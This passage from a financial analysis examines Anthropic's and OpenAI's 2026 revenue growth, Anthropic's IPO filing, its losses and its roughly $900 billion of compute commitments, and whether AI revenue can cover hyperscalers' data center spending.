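Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fall. Two weeks after he wrote, Anthropic announced its October figure, a 14 percent rise in annualized revenue in a month. The rise is encouraging, but it covers only one month. The $10 billion increase amounts to about $770 million of extra billing over 28 days, and a single $500 million accident like the one Axios heard about in May would account for most of it.

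Anthropic warns in the filing that growth in annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply. Companies put many kinds of warnings in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers privately expect. But growth will almost certainly slow, because annualized revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, and another ninefold rise would take it to about $730 billion, roughly Walmart's annual sales.

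### OpenAI's forecast and its later target

OpenAI's revenue grew slowly in the spring, grew quickly in the summer and was flat in the fall. It rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, as customers adopted its newer models and business products. That implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter. In the first quarter, annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion to about $25 billion, which implies roughly $5.6 billion in revenue for the quarter. These figures add up to a little over $22 billion for the first nine months.

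OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months at that rate bring in more than $8 billion, so OpenAI's revenue for the year probably passed $30 billion around the end of November. Another month at that rate would bring the total to about $35 billion.

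OpenAI gave investors the same total in October, but it was still counting on growth that didn't come, so the final figure may be somewhat lower. It is very unlikely to be below $30 billion. OpenAI has therefore beaten the projection that people doubted in the fall of 2025 by perhaps 15 percent, assuming it counted sales through partners the same way then. Anthropic's margin was much larger.

OpenAI is missing its more recent goals. In October it expected to end the year with annualized revenue of about $70 billion. (Coincidentally, an inflated estimate of its current revenue that circulated in September was also about $70 billion.) Reaching that goal from $50 billion at the end of September required growth of about 12 percent a month, which would have brought annualized revenue to about $63 billion by the end of November. Actual annualized revenue was 20 percent below that. *OpenAI's Revenue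 Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources describe a shortfall of the same size.

The year isn't over, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) treats the final result as open. But OpenAI would have to grow by 40 percent in December, which includes a long holiday, to reach $70 billion.

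The Journal's sources blame the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and say that customers have not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in areas like cybersecurity. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI made a similar case to Fortune. In the statement Landymore quotes, OpenAI does not dispute the $50 billion or give revenue figures for its newer businesses.

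The missed target is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI was hoping for $70 billion after an exceptional quarter. The 2025 projection required a pace of only about $43 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI had passed that by September. Two flat months are also a short time. Anthropic barely grew in August and September but had a good October, and OpenAI's own summer followed a sluggish spring.

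Still, the contracts OpenAI signed in 2025 were based on forecasts of about $100 billion of revenue in 2028. To reach that, it has to double its current pace within about two years, so it can't go many months without growth.

### Was the surge a short-lived burst?

Kedrosky's suggestion in March of a "sugar high" could mean that Anthropic's revenue would fall, or only that it would grow more slowly. Revenue had not fallen by the end of October. Every annualized figure Anthropic published was higher than the one before, and the accounts confirm these figures.

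The milder version has done better. If Anthropic had kept growing tenfold a year, as it had for the previous three years, its revenue would have been running at about $21 billion a year in mid-May, $35 billion at the end of July and $61 billion at the end of October. The actual figures were $47 billion, $65 billion and $81 billion. Revenue was therefore more than twice the trend in May but only about a third above it by October. If it stays at the October level through December, it will end the year slightly below the trend.

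This looks like a burst on top of already very fast growth. It fits Kedrosky's explanation that programmers rushed to adopt the new agents, leaving fewer to win over. It fits Mowshowitz's explanation equally well, since customers who preferred OpenAI's models in the summer would also have slowed Anthropic's growth. Between August and the end of September, Anthropic added about $6 billion of annualized revenue and OpenAI added almost $10 billion. In the fall they changed places. Sacra notes that many companies use both suppliers and shift work between them as new models come out.

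In August, You and Bye of Epoch AI added the two companies' revenue together to remove the effect of such switching. Their total mixes gross and net figures, but this affects the level more than the growth rate. Combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and its growth in 2026 up to August was equivalent to a factor of 7.5 over a full year.

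You and Bye had expected growth to slow, and they call its acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing." Young industries usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, because the easy improvements run out and most potential customers have already signed up. They describe growth falling from tripling every year to doubling, then to 50 percent, and eventually to the 20 or 30 percent of a mature technology company.

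If coding agents set off a single wave of adoption, as You and Bye think possible, growth should soon slow, much as Kedrosky expected. But growth may not slow if better models keep making AI useful for new kinds of work.

The disagreement is about how much revenue growth depends on better models and how much on more people using existing models. You and Bye call these progress and diffusion. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, since a company can only adopt a tool once. Progress could keep revenue growing for much longer, but only if each better model brings in new spending. The events of the fall are weak evidence on this point. They suggest that customers switch to the better model, but a customer who moves a budget from OpenAI to Anthropic adds nothing to combined revenue.

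You and Bye noticed in August that growth might already be slowing. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined total nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took around four months to double again. Later figures also suggest a slowdown. At the end of September, the total was about $121 billion, with $71 billion from Anthropic and $50 billion from OpenAI. If OpenAI stayed flat in October, the total was about $131 billion a month later. That is about 25 percent more than in August, a pace that would multiply the total by between two and three in a year. At that rate, the two companies would be growing more slowly than in 2024, before coding agents took off. Three months is too short a period to be sure, especially since some of the slowdown may be seasonal.

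Kedrosky's version also depends on what customers were using the models for, which revenue totals don't measure. If coding's share of revenue fell while the total kept rising, other kinds of work would be replacing it. The estimate that coding made up more than 70 percent of the two companies' revenue dates from June.

Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers, which gives a little more reason to expect its revenue to last. In 2025, almost a quarter of its revenue came from just two customers, according to a Reuters report summarized by Dina (2026) in *We must pay Google the difference*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10 percent. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the twelve months to September, roughly in line with revenue. Those customers supplied 74 percent of the past year's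 revenue, and the rest came from some 40 million smaller ones.

Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Contracted revenue that it had yet to record grew by $3 billion in the third quarter but remained just under a fifth of annualized revenue. So customers were buying more without committing much further ahead.

You and Bye think AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if the models keep improving and the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027. They think this would happen even if the models stopped improving then, because so many potential customers would still be catching up. Reaching $300 billion by then would take growth of about 9 percent a month from the end of October. That is far below the pace of early 2026, but about as fast as the two companies grew between August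 and October, and OpenAI has since reported no growth.

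## What the revenue costs to produce

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, but the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history. Nearly all of the loss was an accounting charge. The business itself came close to breaking even, sooner than Anthropic had expected. The bigger risk is what it has agreed to pay later. By November, when its annualized revenue was $81 billion, it had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute.

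### Why a fast-growing AI company can lose money

Anthropic has to pay for chips to run its models for customers, so each sale adds to its costs. It also spends a great deal on training each new model before that model earns anything. It has to reserve chips for both purposes a year or more ahead, so it can only guess how many it will need.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how training costs can make a company lose money even when each of its models is profitable. In his example, a company spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion to train the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion.

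If the next model does equally well at ten times the scale, it will bring in $40 billion and cost $10 billion to run. If the company then spends $100 billion on training, it loses $70 billion that year. If it holds training at $10 billion, it makes $20 billion. A company can therefore have growing losses even when every model is a good investment, provided each model earns back its cost and training costs eventually stop rising so fast.

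Patel objected that the profit on an individual model is somewhat fictional, because a company that stopped training would keep its margins for only a couple of months before losing customers to whoever had the best model. Amodei accepted that companies have to keep training, but said the cost can't keep multiplying because the economy would eventually run out of money to pay for it. That is surely right in the long run, but investors can't work out from it whether the cost will level off in 2028 or 2035.

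Amodei used another example to explain the cost of reserving capacity. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half of it to serve customers, who will pay $150 billion, and the other half for training. Its profit is $50 billion. The table shows what happens if customers want more or less than the company planned for, with the same $3 of revenue for each dollar of compute that serves customers. (Like Amodei's example, it ignores salaries and other costs.)

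| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

The compute bill is the same in every row, so any revenue above or below the forecast changes profit by the same amount. Amodei, who called the planning a "hellish demand prediction problem," concluded that AI companies make profits when they have underestimated demand and losses when they have overestimated it. On this view, one profitable year is weak evidence about the next, because the company may have made a profit only by buying too few chips.

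### The charge on Anthropic's convertible notes

Nolan reports that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, each worth $10. If the share price triples, the ten shares are worth $300, and so is the note. The company has to report the note at its new value, so it records a $200 loss even though it hasn't paid anyone.

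Anthropic's loss was so large because its own value rose so quickly. If the company in the example had sold the investor ten shares for $100 at the start, it would have reported no loss when the price tripled, and its other shareholders would have ended up in the same position. The notes leave existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company, but they don't reduce the money Anthropic has for paying its bills.

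The same kind of charge accounted for about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025 and for most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. The charges will stop once the notes become shares.

### What the business itself earned

Operating profit or loss, which excludes the notes, is revenue minus the cost of running the company, including training. Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to the draft filing that Dina describes. It then shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026. The table combines figures from several accounts of the filing. The first-quarter operating loss and compute cost are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

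| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$8.1 billion | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.63 | $1.43 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | −13% | 19% | 15% |

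The second quarter looks a lot like the bottom row of Amodei's example. Anthropic made money as its revenue grew by 144 percent and its compute bill by only about 70 percent. The bill grew more slowly because Anthropic could not get chips fast enough, which also forced it to ration what it sold to subscribers.

In the third quarter, Anthropic rented the chips it lacked. It spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term capacity, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't say how much more, but a premium of just 13 percent would account for its entire $567 million operating loss.

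Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity, Rijo reports. These charges were more than three times the operating loss, so the return to a loss is less meaningful than it seems. The adjusted figures, which exclude the donations, are a better guide to the quarter, but they also worsened. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and adjusted costs by about $5.1 billion, so Anthropic kept only a few cents of each additional dollar.

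It is harder to tell how much of the compute bill goes to serving customers and how much to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion. That would be only 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would leave an excellent margin. But the same article puts research computing at $9.7 billion, more than Anthropic's total compute bill of $8.9 billion for the period. At least one of the article's figures must cover something else, so the 15-cent figure is doubtful.

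### What "adjusted" leaves out

Adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, calculated without items the company chooses to exclude. Anthropic excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charges for donations. It includes training costs, without which the figure would be close to meaningless.

For the third quarter, the adjusted margin of 15 percent implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, which is $3.1 billion better than the official result. Donations account for $2.0 billion of the difference, and shares given to employees account for the remaining $1.1 billion or so. Excluding the donations can be justified if they are unusually large this year. Excluding the shares is harder to justify, because employees accept them in place of cash and Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries without them. If share-based pay is counted as a cost and donations are still excluded,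 the margin for the quarter falls to about 8 percent.

Cash flow avoids this argument because it counts only money that came in or went out. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) subtracts $482 million of capital expenditure and gets free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. In January, Anthropic had told investors that it would not have positive cash flow until 2028.

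This is a success, and it weakens the March view that Anthropic's costs were always running ahead of its revenue. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised about $141 billion from investors and still had about $131 billion on hand, so it had used up only around $10 billion since its founding. But the free cash flow looks this good partly because other companies were buying the chips and buildings, which Anthropic will pay for through its contracts over many years.

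### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, a margin of −109 percent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic, by its own adjusted measure, spent 85 cents. The two companies may exclude different items from their adjusted figures, but that would hardly explain a gap this big.

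Part of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins comes from OpenAI's net reporting of some partner sales. Gross reporting would have put OpenAI's annualized revenue for September at about $70 billion instead of $50 billion. If gross reporting also raised third-quarter revenue by 40 percent, the same loss would give OpenAI a margin of about −78 percent, still far below Anthropic's 15 percent.

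The trend is slightly encouraging for OpenAI. In the second quarter it lost $10.1 billion on $6.7 billion of revenue, a margin of −150 percent. The margin improved because revenue grew faster than the loss, but the loss still grew because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. Bloomberg attributed the revenue growth partly to aggressive price cuts, which make it harder to cover the cost of each sale.

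Amodei claimed in February that Anthropic was in a safer position than its competitors because it has better margins and sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the accounts support at least his claim about margins.

### What the $900.9 billion consists of

The total in Anthropic's November 10 amendment covers agreed purchases and signed leases, including leases that have not yet begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, $451.6 billion, including that first year, is due before the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

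The $451.6 billion covers the four and a quarter years from the start of October 2026 to the end of 2030. It averages about $106 billion a year, roughly 30 percent more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion. The bill is $70.7 billion in the first year and then averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. For 2031 to 2045 the average drops to $30 billion a year, but Anthropic will presumably have signed many more contracts by then.

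The first year's bill is manageable because it is less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more by going public. But the bill is also about 1.8 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of compute spending, so the company has committed to a big expansion and needs customers for it.

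Much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments to the three largest cloud companies:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference |
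| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only capacity Microsoft fails to deliver, or if Microsoft breaks the contract |

These are take-or-pay contracts, or very close to it. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion and get nothing for it. Its leases of chips and equipment tied to the chipmaker Broadcom are at least as rigid, since neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults.

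Other deals are less binding. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports that Anthropic could cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI with 90 days' notice. No published figure shows how much of the full $900.9 billion is cancellable. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent of them.

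At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of revenue that the company had yet to record, a fifth of what it owes suppliers in the following year alone. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Anthropic warns in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

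### How the total grew

In late September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the filing that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. Six weeks later, the figure was $900.9 billion. Much of the increase came from counting more of the contracts Anthropic already had.

The $518 billion was the sum of deals with six partners. Almazora lists $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The draft described about 80 percent of the total as firm, which matches the combined share of the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals.

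Some of these deals did grow. The Google minimum rose by $10.2 billion and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agreements with Musk's SpaceX had reached $120.5 billion in the October filing. That is $36 billion more than the draft gave for xAI. Together, these increases account for about $60 billion of the total increase.

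Much of the rest already existed in the summer. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) finds purchase commitments of $265.6 billion and unstarted leases of $321.4 billion on June 30. Together these make $587 billion, more than the $518 billion in the draft, which was first reported three months later. New and amended agreements then added about $245 billion. The categories overlap somewhat, which is one reason journalists reading the same October filing calculated totals between $542 billion and $750 billion. Anthropic had left the total blank and didn't fill it in until November 2, at $895.4 billion.

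The more important growth happened in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's commitments in the same two categories totaled only about $105 billion, which means they grew eight- to ninefold in less than a year. Annualized revenue grew ninefold over nearly the same period, so the ratio of commitments to revenue barely changed, from about 11.6 at the end of 2025 to about 11.1 in November 2026.

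That makes the total look less reckless than it does on its own, but the same ratio is riskier for a bigger company. Anthropic outgrew its 2025 commitments because its revenue grew ninefold in ten months, and it can't count on repeating that growth from $81 billion.

Much of the newer spending belongs to a plan called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that partners build and operate for it, instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud company. It expects this to be cheaper than cloud capacity over the long run, and the plan should replace the costly short-term rentals. It also commits the company for longer. The Broadcom equipment leases last five years, but some agreements for power and buildings last 20, and Global Data Center Hub notes that the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic also has to cover the fuel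 costs of some gas-fired plants, with no upper limit, so the total could exceed $900.9 billion. Anthropic's table of obligations also leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that the company expects to use between 2028 and 2031.

Suppliers are helping to finance Anthropic's spending on computing. AMD, for instance, has agreed to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. Such circular financing worried people in 2025, but even if AMD invested the full $5 billion, most of the money for that capacity would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

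### Would a wrong forecast bankrupt Anthropic?

Amodei himself has warned about such commitments. Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in revenue.

He gave the example of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. But if revenue turned out to be even $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." Misjudging the growth rate by a year, or growing fivefold a year instead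 of tenfold, would be enough to bankrupt the company.

If revenue grew fivefold, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual bill. But Amodei was describing a purchase that Anthropic had decided against. He said the company had bought enough for fairly strong growth, though not for another tenfold year, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. At a conference in December 2025, he had said that Anthropic plans around roughly the 10th percentile of its growth expectations, meaning it sees only about a 10% chance of growing more slowly.

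He said all this when Anthropic's commitments were about a ninth of their present size, so the table below tests his reassurance against the newer figures. It starts from annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 and compares growth of 20 percent a year, typical of a mature technology company, with growth of 50 percent. It assumes that costs other than compute take 27 percent of revenue, as they did in the third quarter on the adjusted measure, and that the compute bill is spread evenly after the first year.

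| Period | Committed payments | Left over at 20% growth | Left over at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $71 billion | −$6 billion | $2 billion |
| Year to September 2028 | $117 billion | −$39 billion | −$8 billion |
| Year to September 2029 | $117 billion | −$24 billion | $47 billion |
| Year to September 2030 | $117 billion | −$5 billion | $129 billion |
| Last quarter of 2030 | $29 billion | $2 billion | $50 billion |
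| Total | $452 billion | −$72 billion | $220 billion |

At 50 percent growth, Anthropic could easily meet its commitments. The surplus in the last column is too high, though, because serving that many customers would take more compute than Anthropic has ordered. At 20 percent growth, it would lose $72 billion over the period, which it could cover with the $132 billion in cash it held in September. To break even by the end of 2030, it needs to grow about 29 percent a year without using that cash, or about 12 percent a year if it spends all of it.

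Amodei specifically feared that a company's growth forecast would be wrong by a year. If Anthropic expects 50 percent growth but revenue stays flat until the fall of 2027 and then begins to grow at that rate, the company would use up about $64 billion, a little less than half its cash, by the fall of 2029 before recovering. A one-year mistake would therefore hurt Anthropic but not bankrupt it. The imaginary company in his example had ordered compute costing a hundred times its current revenue every year, while Anthropic's annual bill to 2030 averages 1.3 times its current revenue.

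A long stall would be much more dangerous. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, the cash Anthropic had in September would run out in the fall of 2029. The money from its stock market listing would postpone that, but a company whose revenue hadn't grown for three years would struggle to raise more. A stall is plausible, since OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October and November, and Anthropic has warned that it may have to lower its prices. Anthropic could try to rent out the computing capacity it didn't need, but if demand for AI were weak everywhere, it would probably receive far less than it was paying for that capacity.

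Anthropic would not bear the whole loss. Developers use a tenant's long lease to get construction loans, Global Data Center Hub explains. A gas plant built for one group of data centers has no other customer to fall back on, as chips from a failed project do, and its lenders are relying on Anthropic to keep paying for as long as 20 years.

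## Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. In June, customers outside China were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI. A data center earns money for years after it opens, so comparing these two figures can't settle whether companies are overbuilding. But most of the revenue needed to pay for these data centers doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic's growth matters to the bubble debate mainly as evidence that this revenue could arrive in time.

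### How much companies are spending

The largest spenders have raised their plans since JPMorgan's March forecast of more than $700 billion in private AI spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what four of them expected to spend in 2026 at two points in the year:

| | Expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
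| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

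The total includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest went into its retail business. But the total leaves out Oracle and every Chinese company. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

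The 2025 argument that hyperscalers could pay for construction out of their own cash flow is much weaker now. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Omar Aguilar of Schwab Asset Management, interviewed in *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026), is still reassured that 60 to 70 percent of the spending comes from giants with strong balance sheets, but he is starting to worry about how many companies are turning to debt.

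### Counting each dollar once

Industry revenue is harder to measure than spending, because AI companies are each other's customers. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a programmer who pays Cursor $100. Cursor passes about $60 to Anthropic or OpenAI for the use of a model, and the model company passes about $30 to a cloud company for compute. All three report their sales honestly, and the sales add up to $190, but only the programmer's $100 is available to pay for software, models and data centers.

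You can avoid this by counting only what each company keeps. Cursor keeps $40, the model company $30 and the cloud company $30, which adds up to $100 again.

Azeem Azhar's team at Exponential View estimated that the AI industry outside China had revenue of $110 billion in the 12 months to June 2026 and an annualized $175 billion in June alone, as Azhar explains in The Intangible Economy's *Full Transcript*. The team estimated the sales of about a thousand companies, modeled the finances of the largest to work out how much of their revenue they pass on to other companies, and checked the result against chip purchases and power capacity. Azhar says the estimate is not an audit. The team's earlier forecast for June 2026 was too low, mostly because Anthropic did so well.

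The gap between the two figures implies that revenue grew about 10 percent a month, if the rate was steady, which is enough to triple it in a year. The market had reached close to $200 billion by August, according to You and Bye. Anthropic and OpenAI added roughly $26 billion of annualized revenue between then and the end of October, so the total may have reached about $225 billion.

June is the middle of the year, so its annualized revenue of $175 billion is a fair guess at revenue for the whole of 2026. Spending of $730 billion is about four times that. In 2025, Exponential View put the ratio of data center spending to revenue at six to one. The ratio has fallen because revenue nearly tripled while spending doubled. It is still slightly higher than it was in the telecom boom, though it would be lower if the spending figure excluded Amazon's warehouses.

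Some of the $175 billion may come from investors rather than customers. Azhar says the total includes what model companies pay for training capacity. The method avoids double-counting when they pay out of sales, but OpenAI also pays with money from investors. Its adjusted operating loss in the second quarter was $10.1 billion, or about $40 billion a year. If all of that went to compute and Azhar's team counted it, customers were spending only about $135 billion a year. The amount from investors is probably smaller, since OpenAI has other costs.

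*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four other published totals from 2025, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The lowest is Menlo Ventures' estimate of what American businesses spent on generative AI, and the highest is a forecast by the research firm Gartner of all AI spending worldwide. Dubach counts only business sales supported by filings or executives' statements, and arrives at $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026. This is a minimum, since many companies don't disclose their AI sales. Azhar's estimate is more useful for comparison with data center spending because it is meant to cover all paying customers, including consumers.

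Most of the money customers spend on AI ends up with data center operators. According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers spent about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which app makers kept $2.5 billion, model companies $5 billion and data center operators $22.5 billion. Nvidia alone sold $81.6 billion worth of chips in the same quarter.

### What the data centers have to earn

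A data center's owner needs to recover what it spent, plus a return on that money. The calculation is the same as for a loan. If you borrow $100 at 10 percent interest and repay it in two equal yearly payments, each payment is $57.62. After a year you owe $110 and pay $57.62, which leaves $52.38. With interest, that grows to $57.62 by the end of the second year, and the second payment pays it off.

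For an amount P, a yearly return r and n years, the formula is:

yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Recovering $700 billion over five years at 10 percent takes about $185 billion a year ($70 billion ÷ 0.379). That figure depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts.

| How long the investment earns money | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $281 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion |
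| 6 years | $161 billion |
| 6 years for 65 percent of it, 20 years for the rest | $133 billion |

The last row roughly follows Google's spending. About 65 percent of what Google spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the chips lasted only three years, as some skeptics think, but the buildings lasted 20, the yearly requirement would be $212 billion. The rate of return matters less than how long the equipment lasts. With five years of use, accepting a 5 percent return instead of 10 percent lowers the requirement from $185 billion to $162 billion, about as much as one extra year of use would.

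These figures count all $700 billion as spending on AI. If a fifth of it serves other purposes, the five-year requirement falls from $185 billion to $148 billion. The figures also leave out any delay before data centers start earning. A year's delay would raise the requirement by a tenth, to about $203 billion. Finally, they are based on a steady income, but the rent for a chip usually falls as better ones come out, so the owner would have to earn more than $185 billion in the early years.

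The biggest omission is running costs, because the $185 billion is what owners need after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. Data center operators also receive only about three-quarters of what customers spend, so customers would have to spend about $247 billion more a year for operators to receive another $185 billion, even if running the new data centers cost nothing. Adding the $175 billion in June, which largely has to pay for older data centers, brings the total to about $420 billion. Customers would be spending that much by the spring of 2027 if spending kept growing at its early-2026 pace, or by about the spring of 2028 if it grew by 4 percent a month.

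Individual projects can do much better. Azhar points to SpaceX, which had put about $26 billion into facilities that it rents to Anthropic and Google. The Anthropic contract alone would bring in that much in 21 months, before running costs. But Anthropic can cancel most of its agreement with Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can't count on the full 21 months of payments.

### Enough revenue for today's data centers

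*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) estimated at the end of November that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. The industry can still be spending four times its revenue because that spending includes data centers that have not opened yet. Suppose a company owns one data center that costs $100 a year and brings in $143. The company is profitable, but if it is building two more of the same size, it may be spending several times its revenue on construction. Once they open, its yearly costs will be $300, and it will need more than twice its current revenue to cover them.

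Warren and Gildea calculate that the industry's infrastructure revenue has to grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. That growth would multiply revenue by 2.7 over two years. Since revenue now exceeds costs by 43 percent, this implies that yearly costs will rise to almost four times their present level.

A growth rate of 64 percent a year is about 4 percent a month. The industry grew more than twice that fast in the first half of 2026, so the target looks achievable. Companies could also lower it somewhat by canceling undelivered chip orders. But reaching it depends largely on OpenAI and Anthropic. An analysis in DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a skeptic's collection of warnings, finds that they owe about half of the roughly $2.1 trillion in contracted future revenue at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. OpenAI's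 flat revenue in October and November is therefore a bigger problem for data center owners than it would be if they had many large customers. Anthropic can't fully make up for it, because it has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments of its own.

Estimates of the revenue the industry will eventually need are much higher than $420 billion because they cover several years of construction. JPMorgan analysts, whom DSHR's Blog cites secondhand, expect $5 trillion of investment over five years and think $650 billion of annual revenue would justify it. Bain consultants put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion.

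Much of this difference could come from assumptions about how long the assets last. By the annuity formula, $650 billion a year gives a 10 percent return on $5 trillion if the assets earn money for about 15 years and cost nothing to run. If they last only five years, the required revenue rises to $1.3 trillion a year, and running costs could bring it much closer to Bain's figure. JPMorgan's number is too low if most of the money goes into chips that wear out or become obsolete within five or six years.

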